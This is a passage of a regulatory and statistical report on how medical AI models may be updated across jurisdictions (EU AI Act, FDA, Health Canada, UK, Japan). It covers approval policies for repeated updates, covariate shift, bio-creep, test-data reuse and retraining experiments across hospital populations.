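The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that a notified body must assess. Those duties were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to August 2, 2028 for medical devices. Until then, an update to a medical model in Europe has to meet the device regulations, but the tests described below don't bind its maker.

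Since July 2026, the Act has allowed makers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, won't serve the purpose. This could help with subgroup testing. The maker may not share the sensitive data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects privacy, but the maker may then lack those patients' data when it needs to run the same check on the next version.

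From 2028, an update's legal treatment under the EU's AI Act will depend on whether it is a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that legislators left the definition unchanged. A change is substantial if the provider (the system's maker) did not plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* adds an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

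*Recital 128* of the EU AI Act describes these learning systems as ones that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. A company that retrains by hand four times a year doesn't fit that description well, but it probably doesn't need the exception, because the general definition already excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. In both cases, the protection depends on how precisely the provider described the change and how closely the notified body examined it, much as it depends on FDA reviewers in the US.

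The bigger difference from American law concerns the data. Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, to the extent that its intended purpose requires. Under Article 42, a provider that trained and tested its system on data reflecting that setting is presumed to meet the requirement about setting. A company whose scans all come from American hospitals can't rely on that presumption for Germany. It would have to argue that the differences between the two countries don't matter for finding pneumonia on an X-ray, and such an argument may well hold for some findings but not others.

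Under the FDA's ordinary test, a switch in the source population matters only for its effect on the device, whereas under the AI Act it could matter even if accuracy holds steady. If the company replaces German scans with American ones in its training set and the new version scores exactly as well in German hospitals, it could argue under the device rules that nothing relevant has changed. Under the AI Act, it would still have to check whether its training data meet Article 10. If they don't, and the first assessment didn't foresee the switch, the update is a substantial modification.

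It's debatable whether a strict rule on training data protects anyone. Where a good test on local patients is possible, the rule may only block useful updates. The argument for it is that local tests are often too small to detect harm in a subgroup, and that representative training data make such harm less likely. The words "to the extent required by the intended purpose" are consistent with either view.

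### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the Act has a separate requirement for systems that keep learning after release. The provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations.

The pneumonia model could easily create a feedback loop. Radiologists in American hospitals see version 1.1's marks on a scan before they write their reports, and the company then uses those reports as the correct answers for training version 1.2. If version 1.1 tends to miss a faint form of pneumonia, and some radiologists trust it and miss those cases too, their reports will label the scans as healthy. Version 1.2 will then learn to treat the faint pattern as harmless. When the company tests it against reports of the same kind, those missed cases will be scored as correct.

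The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to be developed so as to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Such a loop can form when radiologists who have seen a model's output label the scans used to retrain it. A buyer in another country then inherits the resulting habits along with the model. The duty is useful because ordinary acceptance criteria can't catch the problem if the labels are wrong. Having radiologists who haven't seen the model's output label some of the scans is one remedy. It is arguable whether the requirement covers a model that its maker retrains in separate steps, although the loop works the same way there.

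### Two tests for every change

A device maker won't need two separate procedures, because the notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment. But the maker will still have to apply two tests to each change. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a commentary on the guidance, explains that "substantial modification" is a separate concept in the AI Act and does not automatically match a significant change under the device rules. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complained in November 2025 that the term was unclear and duplicative, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. The complaint seems fair. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but someone will still have to work out how they apply to devices.

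If the company starts selling version 1.2 in Germany before August 2, 2028, the Act's high-risk duties won't apply to that version until the company significantly changes its design. Further copies of the same type and model are also exempt. Legislators did not say whether retraining an unchanged architecture on data from new patients changes the "design". If it does, the exemption gives the company a reason never to retrain, which would leave patients with a model that grows less accurate. Otherwise, the company could replace the whole training population and stay exempt. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, so it will matter whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

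Responsibility for a local update depends on who makes it. If the company adapts the model for one German hospital, it has changed a certified device and must apply the same two tests, unless the first assessment covered that adaptation. If the hospital retrains the model itself and the change is substantial, the hospital becomes the provider under the AI Act and takes on all the provider's duties. Few hospitals are likely to want that role, even though the 2026 amendments require the original company to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the hospital technical access for testing.

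All of this may change before 2028. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's duties it will limit because product laws already give equal protection. It may limit the data rules in Article 10. The Commission also proposed a wider reform of the device regulations on December 16, 2025, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The reform would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take devices out of the AI Act altogether. Its members make their money testing products, so it has an interest in keeping the rules. The reform was not yet law in late November. Parliament planned to vote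 on it in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

Outside medicine, the same test will apply sooner and with less outside scrutiny. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers comes under the high-risk duties on December 2, 2027. For most of these systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can plan future changes, assess its own plan and release each update without outside review.

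### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's approach is the closest to that of the US. Health Canada (2023) introduced PCCPs in draft guidance for machine-learning devices. *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, dates the final guidance to February 5, 2025, and notes its emphasis on biological, economic and social differences between patients. RAPS reports that Health Canada's head of digital health has confirmed that the regulator now accepts PCCPs.

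Health Canada can also attach conditions to a licence. It used to do this mainly to get the final report of a clinical trial. For higher-risk devices, it now sets conditions on monitoring after release to ensure that the data apply to the broader Canadian population. It could therefore license version 1.2 on American evidence and require the company to report its performance on Canadians after release, without first making the company collect scans from 7,000 people.

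The drawback is that Canadian patients bear the risk while the data accumulate. A regulatory condition works best for a common disease, where a few months of use are enough to reveal a loss of sensitivity, but it works only if someone identifies the patients the model missed. A company that monitors only flagged scans will find false alarms but not missed cases of pneumonia.

The UK's position is less developed. The MHRA helped write the 2023 principles, so it has endorsed the idea of PCCPs and the suggestion that makers show their data reflect the intended population. But the principles don't oblige the agency to approve any plan, and the three regulators expected each country to implement PCCPs in its own way. The UK also told IMDRF that it has implemented the forum's principles of good machine-learning practice. The 2021 text that the US, Canada and the UK first agreed on includes a principle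 that makers monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining.

Great Britain still accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark, which shows that a device has completed a European assessment. If the company relies on that mark to sell version 1.2 in Great Britain, the notified body's judgment about whether the evidence suits German patients also determines whether British hospitals can get the update, even though the UK has not implemented IMDRF's reliance playbook.

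### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan was early to accept planned changes. Since 2020, its device law has let a maker have a change plan confirmed and then make the changes by notifying the authorities, under a scheme known as IDATEN. The American company would need a separate plan confirmed in Japan, because its FDA plan has no force there.

Japan, South Korea and China report to IMDRF that they have implemented its good machine-learning principles in full and its reliance playbook in part. South Korea and China also say they follow IMDRF's definitions for machine-learning devices, which Japan has adopted in part. Shared terms make it easier to prepare one file for several countries, but the company can't infer from them whether South Korean or Chinese regulators would accept an American retraining plan. It should expect to ask each regulator before promising customers the same version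 everywhere.

### What happens to the next version

The places in the example where the position on PCCPs is clearest compare as follows.

| | Advance approval of changes | Local updates | Data that represent local patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, in an authorised PCCP | Yes, if the plan describes them | The FDA recommends data that represent the intended use population |
| Canada | Yes, in a PCCP | The joint principles set no rule | The principles favour data that reflect the intended population, and a licence may require monitoring relevant to Canadians |
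| EU, December 2026 | No scheme in the MDR, though guidance supports it | Changes to a certified device, with no separate route | Clinical evidence for the intended patients, but no rule on the source of training data |
| EU, from August 2028 as the law stands | Yes, if the first assessment covers the change | Same test, and a hospital that makes a substantial change becomes the provider | Yes, as far as the intended purpose requires |
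| United Kingdom | Endorsed in principle | The joint principles set no rule | The principles favour data that reflect the intended population |

The company then finishes version 1.3, again with American data. In the US, the company can release the update as soon as it passes the tests in the plan. Canadian hospitals can have it at the same time only if Health Canada authorised a plan that covers the same change. In Germany, the company waits for its notified body to assess the change, unless that body has already done so, and British hospitals that use the CE-marked product wait as well.

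The company could hold the American release until every country is ready, which would deny American patients a model that has passed its tests for them. It could let the versions differ between countries, but it would then have to maintain, monitor and document several models at once, each with fewer patients from whom to learn about errors. Or it could write one narrow plan that every regulator will accept, but the changes most likely to be excluded are local ones, which could fit the model to German or Canadian patients.

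Delay can benefit the country that waits. If version 1.3 is better for Americans but worse for Germans, the notified body's review may reveal this before German doctors use it, provided the company supplies results from patients similar to theirs. If the reviewer receives only the American test file six months later, the review has no better evidence than the company had on the day of the American release.

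## What statistical theory says about approving repeated updates

A German reviewer who has only American test results could try to correct them for differences between American and German patients. The standard statistical method, importance weighting, gives more weight to test patients of a type that is more common in Germany than in the American data. It requires two assumptions, and the reviewer can't confirm either from the American results alone. It also deals with only one update at a time, and a series of updates creates further problems.

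### Correcting source results for a different population

Suppose 90% of patients in the source population are under 65, compared with 50% in the target population. A maker measures the share of scans that the old and new versions of its model each read correctly.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | 90% | 95% |
| Patients 65 and over | 85% | 75% |
| Source population | 89.5% | 93% |
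| Target population | 87.5% | 85% |

For a patient of a given age, each version has the same accuracy in both populations. The update still raises overall accuracy by 3.5 points in the source population and lowers it by 2.5 points in the target population, because it is more accurate for younger patients and less accurate for older ones. Testing the update on more source patients would only give a more precise estimate of the 3.5-point gain.

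Importance weighting recovers the target figure from source data. Let p(x) be the frequency of patients with findings x in the source population, and q(x) their frequency in the target population. Let L be the loss, a score for the model's error on one patient, such as 1 for a wrong reading and 0 for a correct one. Then:

average of L in the target = average of L × w(X) in the source, where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

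*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits this result to Shimodaira (2000). In the example, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The new version misreads 5% of younger patients' scans and 25% of older patients', so its weighted error rate is (0.9 × 0.56 × 5%) + (0.1 × 5 × 25%) = 15%, which matches the 85% accuracy in the table.

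*Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) sets out the two assumptions that make the weighted average unbiased. The first is overlap, meaning that every kind of patient in the target population also occurs in the source population. The second is that the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), is the same in both populations.

Without overlap, the formula divides by zero. Suppose a tenth of the target patients have a type of implant that no source patient has, and the model reads 90% of the other scans correctly. Its accuracy in the target population could be anywhere from 81% to 91%, depending on how many of the implant scans it reads correctly. Reweighting the source data cannot narrow that range.

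If the relation between inputs and outcomes differs between the two populations, the formula gives a wrong estimate. Suppose older patients at the target hospitals have often had treatment that changes what a shadow on the lung means, so the new version reads only 65% of their scans correctly. Its true accuracy across all patients at those hospitals is 80%, but the weighted estimate stays at 85%. The maker could detect the error only by using target patients with known diagnoses, and if it had enough of them, it could test the model on them directly.

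Even when both assumptions hold, weighting can be too imprecise to be useful. If 100 of 1,000 source patients are 65 or over, the weighted estimate in the example is about as precise as an ordinary estimate from 360 patients. If only 10 are, the equivalent falls from 360 patients to about 40, because those ten people represent half the target population. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise that uses an exponent to shrink the weights. This makes the estimate more stable but corrects less of the shift, and the best exponent depends on things the analyst doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is.

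In practice the maker also has to estimate the weights. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that this usually means modelling the odds that a patient with given characteristics comes from the source population. If that model is wrong, more data won't correct the estimate. The variance of weighted estimates can also rise sharply as the number of inputs grows, according to *Stratified Learning* (2021). A chest X-ray has millions of pixels, so a maker would have to weight on a short list of characteristics, such as age and scanner type, and assume that the list is complete.

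The maker must also know what kind of shift it faces. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains that under label shift, the correct weights depend on the outcome alone. Weights based on age would therefore give the wrong answer. If prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, each sick patient gets a weight of 0.1 and each healthy one a weight of about 1.2.

If an update looks worse once the maker reweights its results towards German patients, a regulator can reasonably treat that as a warning and expect the maker to explain it. A good weighted result is much weaker evidence, because it depends on an assumption that only German data could check.

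### How small losses add up

Suppose now that the maker tests on the right patients, and its plan allows each update to lose up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity compared with the previous version. A model that starts at 90% can then fall to 70% after ten updates, even though each update was correctly approved under the plan. Biostatisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only had to be "no worse" than the last one.

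Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unacceptable update will pass by chance. A test at the 5% level passes an unacceptable update at most one time in 20. If a maker submits ten unacceptable updates and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied both problems together. In their simulations, a maker keeps proposing new versions and an automatic policy accepts or rejects each one using newly collected patient data. A version is acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity is worse than the reference version's by more than a margin, and at least one of the two is better. They compared six policies:

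- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed keeps the original version forever.
- Reset tests each update against the latest approved version.
- Baseline tests each update against the original version.
- BAC tests each update against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR makes the same comparisons but allows more bad approvals to a maker that has delivered proven improvements.

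The margin was 5 points. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures switched roles with each update. Each update was acceptable by itself, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Average sensitivity at the end was as follows.

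| Policy | Steady decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Model became useless | 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset failed in the first simulation because its reference version got worse with each approval. It approved about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by 7 points. Baseline did badly in the second simulation because its reference was always the original model. Once the model in use had improved well beyond the original, Baseline accepted almost any update, including versions much worse than the one already in use.

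BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so gradual decline counts as an error even if each step was small. Feng and colleagues prove that the expected number of bad approvals within a chosen time window stays below a chosen limit. In the simulations the limit was 0.2 over 15 rounds, so the probability of even one bad approval in that window was at most 20%.

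The policy treats the limit as an error budget. Each new proposal uses part of the budget for its tests, and that part becomes available again once those tests drop out of the window. The policy compares the proposal with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure, so it can run each comparison at the proposal's full error rate instead of dividing that rate among them.

BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of benchmarks. A benchmark is a version that the maker has shown to be better than the previous benchmark. BABR doesn't divide by the number of approvals because a maker could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two similar models.

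These guarantees also delay good updates. When the simulated maker retrained on a growing body of data, average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under BAC, compared with 92.2% under Blind and 57.4% with no updates. All the updating policies ended at 95% or 96%, so BAC's lower sensitivity affected the patients who came before it had enough evidence. A maker also can't extend the window forever, because the budget would never be restored and the tests would become too strict for almost any update to pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave an automatic policy to handle the updates in between.

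### Comparing with the original and the latest version

The FDA's recommendation to compare each update with both the original and the latest version fits these results well. Comparing with the original would have prevented most of the steady decline, and comparing with the latest version would have prevented the large drops in the alternating case. With a 2-point margin on both comparisons, ten updates can take a model at most 2 points below the original, apart from errors due to chance, instead of the 20 points possible when each update is compared only with the latest version.

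The two comparisons can still miss a decline after a model has improved. Suppose the original version has 80% sensitivity and good updates raise this to 90%. Six further updates could then lower it by 2 points each, to 78%. With a 2-point margin, every update would pass both comparisons, but the last version would be 12 points less sensitive than the best one doctors had used. Under BAC's rule, the floor would be 88%.

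A maker can close this gap within the existing guidance. The FDA asks how the plan will evaluate "equivalent or improved performance" against previously validated versions, including the original. A plan could name the best version so far as a third reference, which would take little extra work if the maker has kept the software and can run it on the new test data.

Adding reference versions doesn't limit the number of attempts, however. A maker that submits ten unacceptable updates still has ten chances to pass one by luck. To keep the total risk of passing an unacceptable update at 5%, it could test each of the ten at the 0.5% level, but each test would then need almost twice as many patients to have the same 80% chance of passing a good update. The FDA leaves the error rate for each test to the plan and doesn't limit the error rate for the whole series.

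A plan must also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules. The first releases an update unless the test finds significant harm, and the second releases it only if the test shows that any loss is within an allowed margin. In one of the paper's calculations, the update loses 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the test has a standard error of 10 points. The first rule releases this update 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time. A smaller, noisier test makes the first rule easier to pass, so a maker would have a reason to test on fewer patients.

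The difference grows with the number of subgroups. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update across 32 subgroups, one of which it harmed slightly more than the margin allowed. A rule that blocked updates only for statistically significant harm, with the usual correction for 32 tests, released the update in 99.7% of runs. A rule that required proof of safety in every subgroup released it in 2.6%. The simulation provides little evidence about larger harms, but it shows that the first rule offers almost no protection near the margin.

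An approval rule that demands proof in every subgroup needs enough patients in each one. The individual tests don't have to be stricter, because a bad update must pass the test in the subgroup it harms. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had 35 to 37 test images per digit and a 3-point margin. Further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but none of the candidate updates passed. A hospital with 20 cases of a disease would have the same difficulty and would keep its old model under this rule.

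### Testing again on the same patients

All these calculations assume that each test is fair. Labelled medical data are expensive, so a maker will want to test many updates on the same patients. The developers then learn something about those patients from each result. If they keep the changes that passed and drop those that failed, they gradually fit the model to the test set, even if they never look at a scan in it.

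*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a study with four FDA co-authors, simulates how badly approvals can go wrong when test data are reused. The simulated developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 patients and used each pass or fail to choose the next change. When each change was judged by an ordinary hypothesis test at the 10% level, at least one inferior version was approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the reported AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, while the true AUROC had fallen by 0.025 on average. This is close to a worst case, because the developer was deliberately trying to exploit the test set and the set was small.

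One remedy is to tell the developer only whether an update passed, and to correct for every path the series could have taken. With 15 updates, there are 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 possible tests, because each update may depend on all the earlier results. Dividing the error rate equally among them makes approval very hard. The new methods in Feng and colleagues' study of test reuse instead carry over the unused error budget from an approved update to later ones, and account for how similar successive versions are. In a simulation with 800 test patients and 15 tests of mostly good updates, equal division approved two updates on average and the best new method approved 5.5. The final AUROC was 0.75 with equal division and 0.80 with the new method.

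Another remedy, Thresholdout, adds noise to the test results so that the developer learns less from them. The FDA research page *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that this method reduces overestimation of performance but makes the estimates less certain.

Testing each update on new patients avoids fitting to old ones, but the maker must still account for chance errors across repeated tests. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) takes this approach furthest. It covers AI programs that analyse data, for example to judge whether two drug products behave alike in the body. Before each release, the method tests a frozen version on newly simulated datasets that contain no real effect. The probability of ever deploying a version that raises too many false alarms on such data stays below a fixed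 limit, however many updates follow. This works because a computer can generate any number of datasets with known answers, whereas a maker of pneumonia software has to find real patients for every test.

### When the test patients come from the wrong population

Suppose the maker in the age example reached its new version through ten updates. Each one raised accuracy by half a point for patients under 65 and lowered it by one point for older patients. On source patients, each update is 0.35 points more accurate than the one before, so every update also beats the original. Even if the maker set the margin at zero and tested each update on millions of fresh source patients, all ten would still pass. In the target population, accuracy falls over the ten updates by 2.5 points overall and by 10 points for older patients.

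The FDA's two comparisons don't help here, because the maker runs both on the same patients. Error budgets don't help either, because they only limit how often a test is wrong about the population it samples. In this example the tests are right about that population, but the AI is used in a different one. A separate criterion for older patients would block the updates, because age is an obvious characteristic and the source population includes some older people. The maker couldn't set such a criterion for a difference it hadn't noticed, or for a group missing from the source population.

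Keeping old test sets gives a maker some protection. Burgon and colleagues propose a measure called retention, the updated model's performance on earlier datasets. They consider low retention a possible concern when those datasets represent part of the current intended population. If the original authorisation relied on well-chosen American patients, testing an update trained abroad on their scans could show that it has made the model worse for Americans. But the maker would be repeatedly using the same scans, which would slowly go out of date.

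Populations also change between updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon proved their guarantees for a constant population and test data that represent it. They also simulated a case in which the ranking of the versions kept changing over time. The BAC policy approved updates that looked better only at the time of the test, and it ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version without updates.

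*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy for changing populations that uses recent results to adjust how readily it approves updates. The policy can also abstain, which leaves the decision to the doctor and counts as a fixed loss. Feng proves that if the population changes by only a limited amount between rounds, the average loss over time never exceeds the loss for abstaining plus a margin. The policy needs correctly labelled patients from the target population in every round, which a maker won't have if it went abroad for data because it couldn't find enough local patients.

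*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes reducing the number of local labels needed by running the old and new versions side by side on the cases that arrive in normal use. Where the versions agree, the update has changed nothing, so experts need to label only the cases where the versions disagree. If the versions disagree on fewer than 2% of cases, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 2 percentage points, and nobody has to label anything. Across 785 pairs of old and new models, 56% of the tests of harmless updates needed no labels. When labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. One error budget covers an unlimited series of updates.

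This is the most promising of these methods for a clinic that receives updates from elsewhere, because it tests them on the clinic's own patients. But an update can meet a limit on lost accuracy and still be much less sensitive than the old version. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the two versions disagree on only ten patients. Accuracy can have fallen by at most 1 point. But if those ten are all pneumonia cases that the old version found and the new one misses, sensitivity has fallen by 50 points. For a rare disease, doctors would have to check the disagreements even when there are very few.

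### How large the losses are in practice

The 20-point loss over ten updates is the maximum, and it would occur only if every update used up the whole margin. Makers usually try to improve their models. When Feng and colleagues simulated a maker that retrained on more and more data from the same population, even Reset approved almost no bad updates. In the simulations with serious bio-creep, the researchers had chosen how quickly the proposed models would deteriorate.

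Theory can't determine the acceptable margin either. A 2-percentage-point loss of sensitivity may be acceptable if false alarms fall by half, but unacceptable for a cancer that doctors can cure only when they find it early. The FDA lists how much change is acceptable among the open questions in its research programme.

In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) used real datasets, choosing updates by their scores on one set of data and then checking them on data held back from the start. In 12 retrospective clinical tasks, 20% of the updates that had looked better failed to improve performance on the held-back data. Across all the collections of datasets, medical and otherwise, failures were concentrated among updates with small apparent gains. Of the updates that had appeared to gain half a point or less, 38% to 64% failed, compared with at most 4% of those that had appeared to gain more than 2 points.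 A stricter rule, which judged each update on data that hadn't been used to choose it and required a clear gain, accepted no updates that failed in the clinical tasks.

A maker could therefore avoid many useless updates by ignoring tiny improvements. But Sunaryono counts ties as failures, so the 20% includes updates that did no harm. The held-back data also came from the same datasets as the rest, so the failure rate could be higher when an update is used on a different population.

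## What experiments show about retraining across populations

Sunaryono's 20% failure rate comes from updates that used data from a single collection of patients. To learn what happens when the data come from different hospitals, researchers train a model on old records from one place or period, test it on records from another, and try different ways of reducing any drop in performance.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

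In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used the records of 143,049 adults on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Every 24 hours, their model estimated whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They combined a statistical test for changes in the patient population, which doesn't require data on who died, with two ways of updating the model. These were transfer learning, in which a model trained on data from many hospitals gets further training at one, and continual learning.

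Five of the hospitals were academic and two were community hospitals. Models trained at the academic hospitals transferred to the community hospitals, but models trained at the community hospitals did not transfer to the academic ones. Moving models from community to academic hospitals lowered AUROC by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over. Among younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but AUPRC, which drops when a larger share of alarms are false, fell by 0.26.

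Subasri and colleagues suspect that differences in nursing-home admissions help explain why models trained at academic hospitals transferred better than those trained at community hospitals. Nursing-home residents' share of admissions was about 1.8 times as large at the community hospitals as at the academic ones. But the academic hospitals also had more than twice as many admissions, so their models may have transferred better because they were trained on more data. Either way, a successful test in one direction is poor evidence that a test in the other direction would succeed.

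Training on data from all seven hospitals raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both the academic and the community hospitals. At the community hospitals, training on community data alone raised it slightly more, by 0.05, but the difference is well within the variation in the results. Adding the academic data therefore reduced performance at the community hospitals little, if at all.

The more data from community hospitals the researchers used to fine-tune a model, the worse it performed at the academic hospitals. Testing only at the community hospitals would not have revealed this decline.

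Matching the data to the type of hospital helped at six of the seven sites. At the seventh, hospital 2, the best model left out hospital 3's data, even though both hospitals were academic. The two differed most in their share of patients in a diagnostic category made up largely of people receiving palliative care, for whom the model performed worst. A change control plan that specified only "data from academic hospitals" would have allowed hospital 3's data.

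### Four ways to update

A maker whose model no longer fits its patients can retrain it on pooled data, fine-tune it on recent or local data, recalibrate it, or leave it unchanged. No experiment described here compares all four options on the same patients, but several compare two or three.

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied 496 Americans under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. They divided the patients into six batches by date and put each patient in only one, so every retraining used data from patients new to the model.

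The researchers compared leaving the first model unchanged with retraining on the latest batch only, on a random sample of all earlier patients, and on all earlier patients. The random sample was the size of an average batch. The last four columns of the table below give the gap in sensitivity between two groups, in percentage points.

| Training data | AUROC | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Family income |
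|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, never updated | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of earlier patients | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All earlier patients | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on the latest batch was hardly better than not retraining. Retraining on a random sample of about the same size did clearly better, and adding all the other patients brought almost no further gain. The improvement therefore came more from the mix of patients than from their number. This is encouraging for a maker with limited data, as long as it can draw those data from a wide range of people.

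The subgroup results only partly support the paper's conclusion that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened disparities. By the averages in the table, that method left the smallest gap between boys and girls, and compared with no update it widened only the age gap, by one point. However, it did worse than the two broader methods on age, education and income. Retraining on all earlier patients raised average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.64 in the education comparison, but the AUROC gap between children of more and less educated caregivers grew from 0.07 to 0.10.

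Bilionis and colleagues also counted how often an update reversed the prediction for the same patient and week. Up to 7% of predictions flipped between consecutive versions. By this measure, 5.4% of patients in lower-income families had unstable predictions, compared with 3.6% in higher-income families. A doctor might see a child move from low risk to high risk overnight because of a software update, and could not detect this problem from either version's AUROC. However, all these models were weak, and the table reports averages without confidence intervals, so differences of a point or two between its rows may be noise.

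Recalibration is the mildest of the four. The maker keeps the model and adjusts only its risk estimates, usually with two numbers fitted to local patients:

log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk

As long as b is positive, every patient keeps the same place in the ranking. Recalibration therefore can't cause catastrophic forgetting, but it can't raise AUROC either. It would not have reversed the 0.05 drop in AUROC among older patients in Toronto, because the model had become worse at ranking them. Recalibration suits models like the kidney-injury ones that kept ranking patients well while their risk estimates drifted. Guan and colleagues cite a similar result for regression and machine-learning models that predicted death within 30 days.

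A small clinic can attempt recalibration with data that would be useless for retraining. If 20 of its 1,000 patients died, it can estimate that its true death rate is between about 1.2% and 3.1%. This estimate is rough but good enough to correct a model that predicts an average death rate of 10%. Neither Subasri and colleagues nor Bilionis and colleagues tested recalibration by itself, so a maker can't tell from their results how much of the benefit of retraining it could have gotten from recalibration alone, at much lower risk.

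### How long a model lasts without an update

The case for leaving a model alone depends on how quickly it goes out of date. In the Maryland study of deaths in hospital, which used records from 2016 to 2018, researchers followed four models for two and a half years. According to Guan and colleagues, performance declined gradually after about the first year. The researchers also found that ten-fold cross-validation, a standard way of testing a model on parts of its own dataset, poorly predicted how long the model would last. This would be expected if the parts mix patients from every month, because the test then doesn't measure how well the model predicts outcomes for future patients. In a British study of heart surgery between 2012 and 2019, all on one national dataset, five models also got worse as the patients and the importance of particular risk factors changed.

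Abrupt changes can do more damage, and they are hard to predict. One of the Toronto hospitals began ordering fewer of two common blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After these changes, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and the drop in BNP tests alone lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Yet Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when two other hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one. A maker listing reasons to retest its model would probably have thought of the new test before the change in ordering habits.

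One study simulated 18 months of model updates, from March 2019 to August 2020. Models updated after a detected data shift performed better than models updated on a fixed schedule. The best results came from updating every 120 days on data from the previous 60 days of patients. Longer training led to overfitting and catastrophic forgetting.

The paper reports that these updates raised AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. That number is hard to believe as an average. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, but the same kind of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the diagnostic groups the paper highlights. The paper's main text also doesn't describe a separate period for choosing the update settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning them to the same months in which the researchers measured it. The updates plausibly helped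 during the pandemic, but a regulator should not rely on the reported size of the benefit.

### Whether fairness corrections survive a move

A maker that finds a subgroup gap can try to correct it during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether such corrections still work at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and several correction methods, and tested them on five other datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

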